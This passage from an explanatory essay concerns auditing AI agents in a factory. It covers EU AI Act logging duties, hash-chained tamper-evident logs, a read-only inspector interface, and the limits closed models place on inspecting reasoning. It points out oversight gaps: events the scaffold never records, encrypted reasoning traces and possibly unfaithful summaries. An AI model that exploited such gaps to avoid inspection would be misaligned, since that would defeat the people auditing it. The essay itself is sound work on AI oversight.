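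That article requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and supervise its operation. Under Articles 19 and 26, the company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

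Under the 2024 text, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 for systems in listed areas such as employment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

An agent that orders spare parts for a factory would probably not count as high-risk, but a similar agent might if it were a safety component in a city's water supply.

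Even for such a system, Article 12 doesn't list prompts or reasoning traces among the things to record. Logs that comply with it should usually show what happened, but they show which component was responsible only if the designers include enough detail, and they needn't explain why a model made its choice. Six months may also be too short, since a poorly chosen bearing can run longer than that before it fails.

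### A separate interface for inspectors

Hiding state conflicts with auditing only if everyone has to use the same interface. The factory could hide each agent's state from its peers and open it to authorised inspectors through a separate interface. Morris's sealed values work on the same principle.

In the factory, the arrangement could work like this:

1. The scaffold records every prompt, reply, tool call and change to memory as it happens. The agents can't read or edit this log.
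2. Each entry gets a fingerprint, a short code computed from the entry and the previous fingerprint.
3. The factory regularly sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party, which can't reconstruct the entries from it.
4. An inspector logs in with permission to read the records for a particular incident. The system records what the inspector opens.
5. If the records leave the cause in doubt, the inspector reruns the relevant steps in a copy of the system that can't place real orders.

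If eₙ is the nth entry and H computes the fingerprint, then

`hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ + eₙ)`

where + joins the two pieces of data. If someone later edits entry 12, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one, so the chain no longer matches the copy held outside. This protects entries from later tampering, but it can't reveal an event that the scaffold never recorded. For that, the inspector still needs the supplier's records, the provider's bill and a replay.

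The inspection interface should be read-only. Inspectors who could edit an agent's memory would weaken its protection and might destroy evidence. Other agents must also have no access to the log, because they could come to depend on its contents, as they could with shared traces.

The AI Act contains a legal version of this arrangement. Article 21 lets a competent authority, but not a competitor, obtain a high-risk system's logs from its supplier, as far as the supplier controls them. The authority must give reasons for its request and treat the logs as confidential.

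Hidden state is easiest to reconcile with auditing when one organisation controls how all the agents are set up, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call a governed environment in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They stress that agents that are safe individually may still be unsafe as a group, so the factory should give inspectors one log that covers the whole team. If the pump's manufacturer runs the diagnosis agent on its own servers, the factory can't open that agent's records to anyone. The Agent2Agent protocol has no operation for fetching them, so the two companies would have to arrange inspection in their contract.

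### When the model provider withholds the reasoning

An inspection interface can give access only to what the factory has. If the purchasing agent uses a closed model, the factory's log contains the agent's prompts, tool calls and replies, but at most a summary and an encrypted copy of its reasoning. An inspector with permission to read the encrypted copy still can't decrypt it. The duty in Article 21 has the same limit because it covers only logs under the supplier's control. The company that sells a maintenance system may have no more access to the reasoning than the factory does.

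The inspector could still establish that the prompt contained the correct bore size and that the agent ordered the wrong part. But there would be no sign of whether the model overlooked the drawing, misread it or gave more weight to the stock record. A summary might mention one of these causes, but the inspector couldn't compare it with the original.

The provider could fill part of this gap by running its own inspection interface. An authorised inspector would submit the encrypted copy for one incident and read the decrypted trace on the provider's premises, but would not be allowed to keep it. This would expose far less to competitors than publishing all traces. However, it would require the provider's cooperation, which the factory's design cannot guarantee, and the trace might still be unfaithful.

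A factory that expects to need such evidence can use an open-weight model for its most important decisions. The orchestrator can then store the raw traces, and an inspector can recompute the activations from the saved text.

If the model is closed, the best remaining test is to rerun the purchase with a changed prompt. If moving the bore size to the top of the prompt nearly always leads to the correct purchase, its original position probably contributed to the error, whatever the hidden trace contains. The inspector has to run this test while the provider still offers the same model.
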